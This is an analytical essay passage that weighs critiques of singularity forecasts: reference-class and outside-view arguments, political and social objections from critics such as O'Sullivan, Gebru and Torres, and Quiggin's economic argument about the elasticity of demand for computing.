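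Such strong evidence is hard to find. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). Suppose such a proof was certain if an intelligence explosion was coming. How much it should move a sceptic then depends on how likely the proof was if no explosion was coming. A sceptic who had put the probability of an explosion at 1% should raise it to about 34% if that chance was one in fifty, but only to about 5% if it was one in five.

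A believer will say that a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can probably do AI research as well. A sceptic can reply that mathematics is unusual, because the machine can use a proof checker to find out at once whether it is right, so AI could be brilliant at mathematics without ever setting off a runaway. This is a good reply, and the proof probably raises the odds of a full intelligence explosion by a factor closer to 5 than to 50. Believers also can't multiply the odds by a new factor for every theorem that AI proves, because proving them all takes much the same ability. But a sceptic who goes through this calculation is already discussing what AI can do, which goes well beyond counting failed prophecies.

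### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky replied that the experiments supporting the outside view concern much easier problems. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they had finished earlier essays one day before the deadline too. They would have predicted better by relying on that experience instead of their plans.

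Yudkowsky fully accepted using past essays to predict how late a new one will be, because there are plenty of them, the new essay resembles them as closely as they resemble one another, and the same habits cause the delay each time. He compared it to drawing another ball from the same barrel. There are no past self-improving AIs to draw on, so he called any comparison with farming or with failed prophecies reasoning by analogy, which he thought deserved much less trust.

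Yudkowsky also complained that anyone can choose a reference class to suit a conclusion, and called the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". Taw grouped the singularity with failed prophecies and predicted that nothing would happen. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry, which he treated as earlier growth modes, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the beginning of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that people who expect business as usual end up looking ridiculous. He preferred to reason about causes, and accepted that this supports only vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself explosively.

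The choice of class depends on what a person means by "singularity." One commenter observed that if the word means that present models of society will stop working, the prediction belongs with other claims that current theories have limited validity, which nearly always turn out to be true. If it means that a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time, the prediction belongs with theories that were nearly all mistaken.

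But the three people in Yudkowsky's example are answering slightly different questions. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's reference classes contain only changes that happened. These help to show what another such change would be like, but not how often people who predict one are right, because nobody predicted the origin of life or the invention of farming. Taw's class consists of predictions, so only it bears on how far to trust someone who makes one. Taw's point about trust can therefore still hold even if Hanson's and Yudkowsky's classes are better for other purposes.

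The same distinction applies to a passage Yudkowsky wrote around 2006. He objected to grouping AI with other parts of an imagined future, such as skyscrapers, flying cars and artificial blood cells that would let people hold their breath for most of a day. He wrote that "sufficiently tall skyscrapers don't potentially start doing their own engineering" and that humanity did not come to dominate the Earth by holding its breath longer than other species.

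This is a good answer to anyone who compares AI to the flying car as a machine. A flying car can't design a better flying car, so its failure is weak evidence about a technology that might improve itself. It is a much weaker answer to taw. It explains why AI would matter enormously if it worked, but Good understood that in 1965 and still expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

### Would the method rule out everything new?

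Many of taw's commenters thought that the same argument would have ruled out things that later happened. Every attempt at powered heavier-than-air flight had failed before the Wright brothers, and there was a time when nobody had mass-produced 16-nanometre chips. One critic asked whether taw's principle was that on average "nothing ever happens for the first time". Another pointed out that people reject perpetual motion machines because of physics, and would not be so confident if they had only a list of failed inventors.

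The critics are right that a record of failure can't show that something is impossible, but it can still be a good guide to betting. Someone who bet against every would-be aviator of the nineteenth century would have won every time. Laplace's rule would have given each new attempt a few per cent chance of success at most, which was reasonable for an inventor about whom nothing else was known. That estimate would have been too low for a bettor who knew that the Wrights had tested their wings in a wind tunnel and practised with gliders.

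Yudkowsky also used taw's method against the opposing view by naming a class of his own, "beliefs that the future will be just like the past", and assigning it a success rate of zero. A reader answered that this misstates the alternative. People can doubt the singularity without believing that everything will stay the same. They only have to believe that the singularity as its writers describe it probably won't happen, which leaves room for many other large changes. The reader was right, and this is why the failure of forecasts that nothing will change does not support any particular forecast of transformation.

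Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, wanted to drop the term "outside view". *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) begins with a remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, so people must use the outside view to understand one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can, and a takeoff is its rapid improvement once it exists.) Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count.

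He then listed what he had heard people call the outside view. Besides true reference classes, the list included extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to the majority, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He put one well-known forecast of AI timelines on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people were using the good reputation reference classes have earned in forecasting to make their hunches seem credible.

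A reviewer found this too absolute, arguing that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy". The reviewer thought it better to advise people to stop and say which method they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept using both terms, one for reasoning from patterns and the other for reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either was better.

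By Kokotajlo's standard, Pinker's argument of 2008 is an analogy. Pinker chose domed cities and jetpacks because they had failed, and did not count the forecasts that came true. Taw's version is closer to a real reference class, but taw never listed the cases, so nobody could check that the success rate was zero. One commenter asked for a proper dataset of long-range forecasts about science and technology and how they turned out, which is what the argument needed. (Researchers have since measured some of these records.)

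### The trouble with arguing from the details

Sceptics can fairly reply that reasoning about causes also has a poor record on the distant future, even if it may seem the natural alternative to unreliable reference classes. Another LessWrong user suggested that the right reference class for the singularity was people thinking about things far from the clear feedback of everyday life. He argued that very clever people, including Stephen Hawking and Kurzweil, had said absurd and contradictory things about the subject, some with great confidence. He did not exempt Yudkowsky or himself, and thought that better feedback and a larger, more varied group of researchers might help.

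A student whose essay plan was too optimistic finds out within days, but someone who predicts the world of 2045 has to wait until then and may meanwhile hear mostly from people who already agree. Long arguments make overconfidence worse. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on an economics blog, quoted with broad agreement Pinker's complaint about chains of abstract reasoning with one dubious assumption after another. If an argument has five necessary steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, its conclusion is only 33% likely. People rarely feel that much doubt when every step sounds plausible. But multiplying the probabilities is only fair if the conclusion needs every step, and there may be several routes to powerful AI.

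Sceptics' inside-view arguments have not done well either. In *Tech Prophecy*, Pinker wrote that AI was restricted to problems that require "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning". About three years later, he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took part in an exchange about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker and several others found GPT-3's blunders more impressive than its abilities.

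In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) went through these doubts. In 2022, AI models were failing at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then one more. Alexander reports that Pinker guessed larger models would not fix this, but GPT-4 soon did. In 2023, Pinker noted that AI could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander concluded that progress will level off at some point, but that nobody has a compelling argument that this point is just below human ability.

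The proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes the claim about abstract reasoning. It does much less to weaken another argument in the same essay by Pinker, that an intelligent system has to learn about the world by testing explanations against it, one subject at a time and no faster than events unfold. Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or bridges to age, so Pinker may still be right about the pace of experiments. The flying car objection neither depends on this point nor supports it.

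Both sides' difficulties come mostly from a lack of feedback, and some claims about AI now get much more of it than others. People who say that AI will do most AI research within a few years will soon find out whether they were right, and can correct themselves along the way. The record of failed predictions is a reasonable basis for starting with low confidence in such claims, but a few years of measurements should outweigh it. Kurzweil's date of 2045 and detailed accounts of what a superintelligence would do to the world get far less feedback. Low confidence in them remains appropriate, even for someone who finds the reasoning persuasive, because people also found the reasoning behind many of the failed predictions persuasive.

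## The critics who say politics and society are left out

People who make the social context critique usually run four claims together:

- Technology does not move by itself, because people, companies and governments choose what to build.
- Speculation about the future draws moral attention away from present problems.
- Visions of the future show what people hoped or feared at the time, and are not real forecasts.
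- The story of the singularity serves the powerful.

The claim about choice could show that the forecast is false, if people are likely to make choices that prevent a singularity. The claims about attention, wishes and power are mostly about how forecasters behave and why others believe them. Forecasters can be right or wrong whether they are greedy or honest. Someone who confuses a forecaster's conduct with the accuracy of the forecast might ignore a true warning because a rich man gave it, or excuse the way a company treats its workers because its forecast came true.

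### Who decides what gets built

Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, argues against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own force and society has to adapt. He finds this belief among both optimists and pessimists. Companies promise that general AI will free people, while popular films and novels show machines controlling them, but both assume that general AI will arrive. As a social constructivist, Davis thinks people develop technologies for purposes they already have, so understanding a technology requires asking who wanted it and why. He argues that companies pursue general AI to extend their power, until they have the final say over how people live and elected governments can't hold them to account.

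This is a claim about what AI is for. Davis says the story about AI concerns him more than its development, and he accepts that general AI is possible, but not that it is probable. He has two other reasons for doubting it. The first is that the AI of 2021 could do only the particular tasks it was built for, which is now out of date. The second is that futurists have kept postponing the date by a couple of decades since their first predictions failed, which is the flying car objection again. Someone could reject both arguments and still agree with Davis about who wanted the machines.

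Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, argues that transhumanists leave out present social conditions because the changes they expect are so radical that those conditions seem irrelevant. But the changes have to begin in existing society, and its institutions will affect how fast they come and whom they help. Thomas acknowledges that some transhumanists, such as James Hughes, do consider this. His main doubt is whether enhancement technologies developed under present-day capitalism can bring the inclusivity and plurality that transhumanists promise. That is a reason to worry about the technologies' effects, and it assumes that at least some of them will arrive.

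The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because people who believe in it no longer feel responsible for what happens. A blog run by The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, quoted him with approval while arguing with a transhumanist. The blog's three writers disagreed about whether a singularity could happen. One found many of transhumanism's broad predictions basically implausible, while the other two thought a good number of them possible in theory. All three agreed that a singularity was not inevitable and that people would be wrong to choose it.

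Their position is consistent, because something can be possible without people having to accept it. AI researchers can make the same distinction about their own work. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) urged them to stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of the field, advice that only makes sense if researchers are free to pick other goals.

Singularity writers can accept nearly all of this. Pollsters forecast elections, even though the results depend entirely on human choices. A critic who cites freedom of choice against the forecast has to name a choice that would prevent a singularity and show that people are likely to make it. Vinge thought they were not, because of rivalry between countries. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), calls this kind of reasoning paranoid and says that it rules out any real pause or democratic debate. He may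 well be right about its effect on policy. But even if the competitors could agree to end the race, it will continue unless they do, and Vinge predicted that they would not.

Social forces can also speed a technology up, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the critics. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) points out that Moore's law described the progress of computer chips so well partly because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep to it. This weakens Kurzweil's argument, because the trend is not a law of nature and may end when manufacturers stop paying to sustain it. But it also shows that companies made chips improve faster than they otherwise would have.

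O'Sullivan says much the same about AI. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join companies because they see the future being built there, and governments avoid regulation so as not to handicap their own firms. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the Biden and Trump administrations both used investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American AI companies ahead. If these accounts are right, politics and money have so far mostly brought powerful AI closer, and a forecaster who left them out would have predicted too little progress.

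Money and political will are not always enough to advance a technology. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative meant to produce general advances in AI. According to the AI Now Institute, it failed even on its own terms. So a forecaster who accepts that people shape technology still needs details about a particular technology, such as who is paying for it, who could stop it and what they want, to decide whether to move a predicted date earlier or later.

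### Attention to the present

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher who wrote about the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report, makes the best case for the claim about moral attention, though he also argues separately that technological progress has slowed. He accuses singularity believers of carrying off the moral imagination "into a speculative no-man's-land". His example is the "lab on a chip", a device that takes many measurements from a single drop of blood. Enthusiasts saw the number of measurements rising and assumed that the chips would soon detect future diseases with near certainty. Other people then began to worry about the ethics of doctors routinely telling patients about coming illnesses that nobody could cure.

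Nordmann objects that the chip supplies only data. To recognise a coming disease in the data, doctors would need great advances in biology, pathology and physiology, and they already have more measurements than they can use well. He concludes that people were debating the ethics of an imaginary device while neglecting the problems of real ones. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because doctors in 2008 could already tell some patients that they would develop Huntington's disease, which had no cure. Thinking about the imaginary device might have helped with such cases.

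Nordmann's other example is a brain implant or sensor that sends a person's thoughts to a computer. In 2002 people could send two bits a minute, and in 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Some enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 the devices would be as fast as speech. Nordmann replied that sending the bits took intense concentration, which made it far more tiresome than talking, and that removing this obstacle would require much more knowledge of how thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

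In both examples, Nordmann first argues that a forecast is bad and then complains that people are wasting attention on it. If a singularity were likely within twenty years, thinking about it would be prudent, and few people would call it a distraction. The complaint therefore gives no reason to doubt the forecast, because only someone who already doubts it would accept the complaint.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, reaches the same conclusion while defending the people whom Nordmann's successors criticise. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might drive humanity extinct in thirty years. Brennan says the disagreement is about facts and has little to do with philosophy. This goes slightly too far, since people also differ over how much a small chance of a huge disaster should count against certain harm to people alive now. But it is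 true of most of the disagreement, because most people who worry about AI think the danger is large and close.

O'Sullivan updates the complaint with harms from AI already in use. He writes that handheld devices in Amazon's warehouses set workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. People in poor countries watch videos of violence and child abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter out such videos. Border agencies use AI to judge from asylum seekers' voices and faces whether they are telling the truth. He thinks talk of superintelligence makes these harms seem minor, because there is little point in reorganising workplaces if work is about to disappear.

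His evidence that concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms is weaker than his evidence of the harms themselves. He cites an American executive order whose strongest duties fell on developers of very large models, a British task force on extreme risks, and the part of the European Union's AI Act that deals with general-purpose models. But by his own account the executive order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination, and the AI Act also regulates present harms, so these governments were addressing both. To show that concern about extinction displaced concern about warehouse workers, he would need some evidence that legislators would otherwise have addressed warehouse conditions. Labour law was already lagging behind workplace technology long before governments discussed superintelligence.

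Individuals and charities also often work on both present and future problems. Brennan mentions people who work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Large funders in the same movement divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that mainly affect the future. They reason that the cheapest ways to do good in each field run out, so spreading the money does more good than spending it all in one field. Much of what helps people in the short run, such as peace, education and fewer cases of malaria, would also help humanity handle a dangerous technology.

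Some competition still remains, because a grant can be spent only once and a young researcher can choose only one career at a time. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* transcribes an event at which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru said that believers in superintelligence had once been a fringe group that people in AI could avoid. Within a few years, she said, they were at the forefront of the field's funding, and she felt that they were preventing her from doing her job. This is one person's experience, but it is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim about attention.

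A recent lull in public talk of extinction offers a rough test of whether such talk keeps present harms off the agenda. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed that the public had largely moved on from the subject since more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, they should then have received more attention. The Centre's description is casual, but it says people turned to using AI for work, for school and for planning their children's birthday parties, and it does not mention warehouse workers.

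### Old futures and present wishes

Richard Jones, a physicist who works on nanotechnology, argued that futurism is "not, in fact, about the future at all" but about the present, and about people's hopes and fears for the direction society is taking. In his view, later generations laugh at flying cars and silver jumpsuits because the hopes behind them have gone out of date. The critic Dale Carrico quotes and builds on these remarks on his blog, Amor Mundi, where he recommends treating futurists' writing as a symptom rather than a prediction.

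Jones thought transhumanists showed too little imagination rather than too much. They had a single fixed vision, which was starting to show its age, and could not imagine the many other futures that might unfold. Carrico agreed, and was astonished at how little the vision had changed since a 1990 book about transhumanists. He thought people who really expected an incomprehensible transformation should have revised their picture of it more often.

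In the comments on *Coming soon (or not)*, a 2008 post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones defended the comparison between the singularity and religious visions of the apocalypse. He quoted a passage in which Kurzweil says evolution moves towards the qualities monotheists attribute to God, and calls freeing human thought from its biological limits an essentially spiritual undertaking. Jones said that people have been promising eternal life for a very long time, so anyone who knows this history should first ask what is different this time.

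A commenter named Steven replied that such comparisons with religion distract from the technical issues. He argued that religions have produced so many ideas that one can find a religious version of almost any proposal to overcome human limits, and that an engineer's proposal is not false just because a religion had the idea first. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist, added that many people find the comparison so appealing that they use it instead of thinking.

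Steven's reply is right about ideas in general, and one of Jones's own examples supports it. Jones mentioned that Isaac Newton held some very odd religious beliefs, including that the apocalypse was approaching. Those beliefs are a good reason to ignore Newton's views on the apocalypse, but nobody would reject his laws of motion because of them. Jones himself called the religious comparison a digression and based his case against tiny medical robots on physics. He thought the designs that enthusiasts favoured relied on mechanical principles unsuited to the warm, wet conditions inside a body.

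The claim about wishes is relevant to whether a forecast is true in one respect, because a wish tends to push a forecast in a known direction and a listener can correct for it. Jones singled out people who promise to halt ageing soon enough to save their audience, especially when the audience includes possible donors. A forecaster who wants to live for ever has a motive to put the date within his own lifetime, so a sensible reader will expect the true date to be later. This is a reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates more than Hanson's, since Hanson put his fast mode of growth well beyond his own lifetime.

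But this correction is much harder to apply to people who predict extinction, since they aren't predicting what they want. Jones can say they are expressing fears, and perhaps they are, but an explanation that covers both hopes and fears fits any forecast that anyone cares about, including correct ones. For example, people in the 1930s who expected another world war were also expressing the fears of their time.

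Annalee Newitz made a livelier version of the argument in io9's *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen* (2010). One believer had told Newitz that after the singularity, eating potato chips would bring sublime ecstasy. Newitz thought this was typical of believers, who imagine the present with everything improved, as children imagine Heaven. Newitz argued that real technologies solve some problems and create others that nobody foresaw. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria then evolved resistance to it. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century pamphlets promised that machines would bring an age of leisure, but in the mid-nineteenth century Friedrich Engels found people's lives in Manchester ruined by pollution and crowding.

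Newitz's history is a good argument against expecting the singularity to bring paradise, although it overstates the case against penicillin, which has saved far more people than resistant bacteria have killed. It is a poor argument against Vinge's singularity, which was an unforeseeable change but not necessarily a good one. Newitz calls penicillin and industrial machinery "Singularity-level" technologies, and says it is only a slight exaggeration that people no longer live on the same planet as in 1750. Newitz's industrial pamphleteers lived through an enormous change and failed to foresee its results, so they fit Vinge's description better than the article's title.

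### Who gains from the story

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the term TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to spread through space and remake it. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future.

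In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century British and American eugenics. According to the paper's summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, the same discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI. The summary adds that this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers talk about "safety" to avoid being held to account. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which others can test for safety. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that the TESCREAL ideologies are a central reason why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI.

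Brennan accepts that the label is useful. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but they share assumptions that outsiders can easily miss, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the stars.

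Even if the history is entirely right, it does not show that AGI is impossible or far off. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the idea of correlation to statistics, and statisticians use it without sharing his politics. The history could matter to the forecast if singularity writers had taken from eugenics the idea that intelligence is a single quantity by which everyone can be ranked, and if their argument needed that idea. Some of them do write as if intelligence were such a quantity, but Good's argument needs only machines that are better than people at designing machines.

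Torres, one of the harshest critics of the people who predict disaster, expects disaster too. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that a global catastrophe is almost certain sooner or later if advanced technologies continue to develop at the current rate. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna deny the forecast itself. The publisher's summary answers the question of whether AI is going to take over the world with a flat "no", and blames such fears on corporate hype. Bender and Hanna regard AI as a marketing term for various kinds of automation that help to concentrate power. They see "boosters", who promise wonders, and "doomers", who predict catastrophe, as alike, since both make the product sound all-powerful. Religion News Service quotes their slogan, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". It also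 quotes the science writer Adam Becker, who wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025) and argued in The Atlantic that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem.

Bender and Hanna's claim that the technology cannot do what companies say directly challenges the forecast, but it has not held up well. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, says that their picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020 but does not seem to have advanced since. The mathematics AI has done since then makes that hard to dispute. Their claim about power doesn't depend on AI being useless, though. It has grown stronger as AI has improved, because a company that can automate skilled work has more power over workers than one that only pretends it can.

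The critics have a better point about definitions. In *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from the book, Bender and Hanna call the meanings of AGI and superintelligence fuzzy at best. The AI Now Institute cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would count as achieved once AI could produce $100 billion in profits. Nobody can check a forecast that uses such a loosely defined term. A forecast that AI will do most of the work of building better AI is easier to check, which is one reason to prefer it.

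O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the broadest argument about power. He says that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. In his view, warning of a terrible danger that only they understand makes them seem indispensable and lets them escape ordinary scrutiny. He argues that the vague timing of AGI predictions also helps them, because five to twenty years is near enough to justify huge investments but far enough away that nobody has to answer for the results yet.

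O'Sullivan's best evidence is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The board, which was supposed to put the company's mission before profit, dismissed him because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman came back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. O'Sullivan concludes that the company cared about profit and had never really been trying to save humanity. The episode shows that the board could not control the company when it mattered. It is not evidence about whether superintelligence is near, but if it is near, the board's failure is much more alarming.

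O'Sullivan seems to accept this separation. He wants workers to have a say in how employers use algorithms, citizens' assemblies with real authority, proof of safety before deployment, and international limits on the most dangerous research. He writes that none of this is about whether AGI arrives. But he also says that the fundamental question is who benefits when people believe AGI is coming, not whether it is coming. Both questions matter, but answering one doesn't answer the other. Sunscreen companies, for example, benefit from the true belief that sunlight causes skin cancer.

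A speaker's motives do affect how much weight their word deserves. If an executive would announce that superintelligence was near whether or not it was, then by Bayes' rule the announcement should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of how likely that is. This is a good reason to stop believing in the singularity for someone who believed only because Altman did, but it gives no reason to change to someone who relies on measurements by outside testers or proofs that any computer can check.

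Nordmann described a subtler problem with testimony, which can arise even when everyone is honest. When a project brings together engineers, physiologists and economists, each has to trust the others about their own fields. All want to believe that their contributions will combine into something wonderful, and none is in a position to say that the whole is unrealistic. So, he wrote, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". This is a good reason to discount agreement among experts who work together, especially when the forecast depends on several fields at once.

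### One essay from September 2026

The British writer M. F. Robbins (2026) combines most of these claims in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*. In 1009, when a Viking army threatened England, King Æthelred ordered three days of fasting and prayer, and a few years later the Archbishop of York preached that the world was nearing its end. Robbins says that such visions largely concerned the elite, while ordinary people dealt with the violent noblemen who turned up in their villages. He sees the same pattern in a letter that a group of peers, members of parliament and the Bishop of Hereford sent to the prime minister as part of a campaign by the group ControlAI. The letter warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade and asked for a law against creating superintelligence.

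Robbins found very few signs that the public shared this fear. Three-quarters of Britons thought the country was becoming a worse place to live, but AI had not come up in a regular Ipsos survey that asks people, without prompting, which issues concern them. He attributes the politicians' interest to rich American lobbyists. He also says the proposed law is so broad that the government could arguably regulate the graphics card in a games console like nuclear material.

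If hardly anyone in Britain lists AI among the country's problems, predictions of extinction have not captured the public's attention, although they may have taken some of Parliament's time. The polling doesn't test the forecast itself, because voters' worries are poor evidence of what AI can do. Robbins's medieval story also gives some support to both sides, since the world did not end but the Vikings were a real danger and burned Oxford.

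Whether his criticism of the bill is sound doesn't depend on what happens with AI. But the letter counts against the claim that believers treat technology as moving by itself, because its signatories think superintelligence may come soon and are asking Parliament to forbid it. In a 2023 article that Robbins quotes, Yudkowsky went further and called for shutting down every large computing cluster used for AI and enforcing the ban by airstrike if necessary. Robbins suggests that if the signatories meant what they said, they would support that too. They may be inconsistent, or they may doubt that airstrikes would work, but in either case they could still be right about the danger.

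Other writers that autumn were more careful to separate motives from facts. Sumner (2026), in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, noted that the public had quickly decided AI was a paper tiger after the heads of the largest American AI companies asked the government to stop them. Sumner was willing to call those executives liars but still warned that their products could cause a worldwide disaster.

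Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, listed two popular theories about why the companies were issuing such warnings. They may want regulation because it would burden smaller competitors more, or they may want to keep a financial bubble inflated by making AI look like the most important technology in history. O'Sullivan, by contrast, thinks the warnings help companies keep regulation to a minimum. Critics can find a selfish motive whether a company asks for rules or resists them, so the motive is a poor guide to whether the warning is true. Archer put the theories aside and asked how a machine would kill eight billion people.

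## The critics who say economics is left out

Economists who doubt the singularity mainly question the last premise of Good's argument, that very capable machines would change the world quickly, and say little about motives. They can grant that computers will keep improving very fast and still ask how that would affect everything else people make and buy.

### A book that took six weeks to arrive

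The Australian economist John Quiggin sketched this argument in September 2005 in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. About a week later he posted *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, his review of *The Singularity Is Near*. He reposted the review in 2012 as *Singularity review repost*, saying he saw little need to change it, and again on October 19, 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. The new subtitle repeats the flying car objection by comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always twenty years away, but the review itself doesn't depend on that comparison.

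Quiggin thought progress had been extraordinary for people whose lives centred on computers but had become very slow elsewhere. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive by post from the American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to come by steamship. Yet Quiggin could download shelves of books in minutes for a few cents, while his great-grandfather had only the telegraph for sending messages abroad. Outside computing, Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier just to shop and get to work, and a haircut took as long as it had a century before.

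In 2005, one of Quiggin's readers gave another example. Paul Revere took about an hour to ride from Charlestown to Lexington in 1775 to warn that British troops were coming. Cars can go many times faster than his horse, but the reader said the trip still takes about an hour.

Quiggin complained that singularity writers dismiss such facts. They argue that slow cars won't matter if people can upload their minds and send them at the speed of light, and that slow shipping won't matter if tiny machines can assemble goods on the spot. He found this unconvincing because it defends one forecast with two others. But his own example shows that people can sometimes avoid a slow step instead of speeding it up. A reader in Australia can now buy Kurzweil's book as an e-book in seconds, although ships are hardly faster than in 2005. This works for books because they are information, but it wouldn't work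 for physical goods such as chairs.

### Quiggin's test

Quiggin took Moore's law seriously and saw two possible consequences for the economy. Computers might keep doing mostly what they already did, much faster and at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would fade away. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each industry would start to improve as fast as computers do. That had already happened in communications, where productivity growth had been 4 or 5% a year for decades and then, around 1990, jumped to about 70% a year for anything that could be sent digitally.

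He proposed telling these futures apart by the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more computing people buy when its price falls. If the elasticity is *ε*, the quantity people buy is proportional to the price to the power −*ε*, so spending, which is price times quantity, is proportional to the price to the power (1 − *ε*). When the price halves, spending rises by 41% if the elasticity is 1.5, falls by 29% if it is 0.5, and stays the same if it is exactly 1.

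This matters because an industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. If computing grows by 40% a year, it adds 1.6 percentage points to economic growth when its share is 4%, and 16 points when its share is 40%. If the elasticity is above one, computing's share keeps rising as computers get cheaper, and growth in the whole economy eventually speeds up. If the elasticity is below one, computing's share shrinks towards zero.

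Growth stays at the familiar rate of about 3% only if the elasticity is very close to one, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge. He estimated that computing had become about a million times cheaper in thirty years. Leaving aside other influences on demand, an elasticity of 1.5 would have multiplied spending on computing by a thousand, and even 1.1 would have quadrupled it. Quiggin thought the true figure was slightly above one. He suggested it might stay near there because many problems may be like weather forecasting, where each modest improvement requires several times as much computing as the last.

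The economist J. W. Mason, commenting in 2005 under the name Lemuel Pitkin, objected that the elasticity of demand changes as a good gets cheaper. If nuclear power had made electricity too cheap to meter, as its enthusiasts once promised, nobody would have filled an office with desk lamps. Quiggin replied that people would have found new uses for free electricity, such as electric cars, and that the number of computations people wanted had grown even more than the price had fallen.

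Mason made a better objection under the 2012 repost. Government statisticians count a faster computer as more computing. Suppose people buy a million computers at $1,000 each in two successive years, and the statisticians judge the second year's machines to be 10% better. In the statistics, the price of computing has fallen by about 10% and the quantity has risen by 10%, so the measured elasticity is about one, even though buyers did the same thing in both years.

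The measured elasticity is one minus the ratio of the change in spending to the change in price, with both changes in logarithms. If spending falls by 20% while the price halves, the elasticity is 0.68. If statisticians adjust for quality and decide that the price fell by 99%, the same drop in spending gives 0.95. A large enough quality adjustment will bring the measured elasticity of almost any industry close to one.

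Mason also cited figures showing that between 2001 and 2011 the value of all the computers in America rose by 3% in current dollars, while the official index of their quantity rose by 133%. These figures imply an elasticity of about 1.04. Because the share of spending on computers had been falling, Mason concluded that the evidence was sufficient to rule out a singularity.

His objection is a good reason to distrust measured elasticities, but it doesn't undermine Quiggin's test, which can use computing's share of the economy instead. That share is a ratio of dollar amounts, so it requires no judgement about quality. In his slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) puts information technology's share of American output between roughly 3 and 4.5% since 1985. Computing therefore neither became a negligible part of the economy nor came to dominate it during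 four decades of rapid progress.

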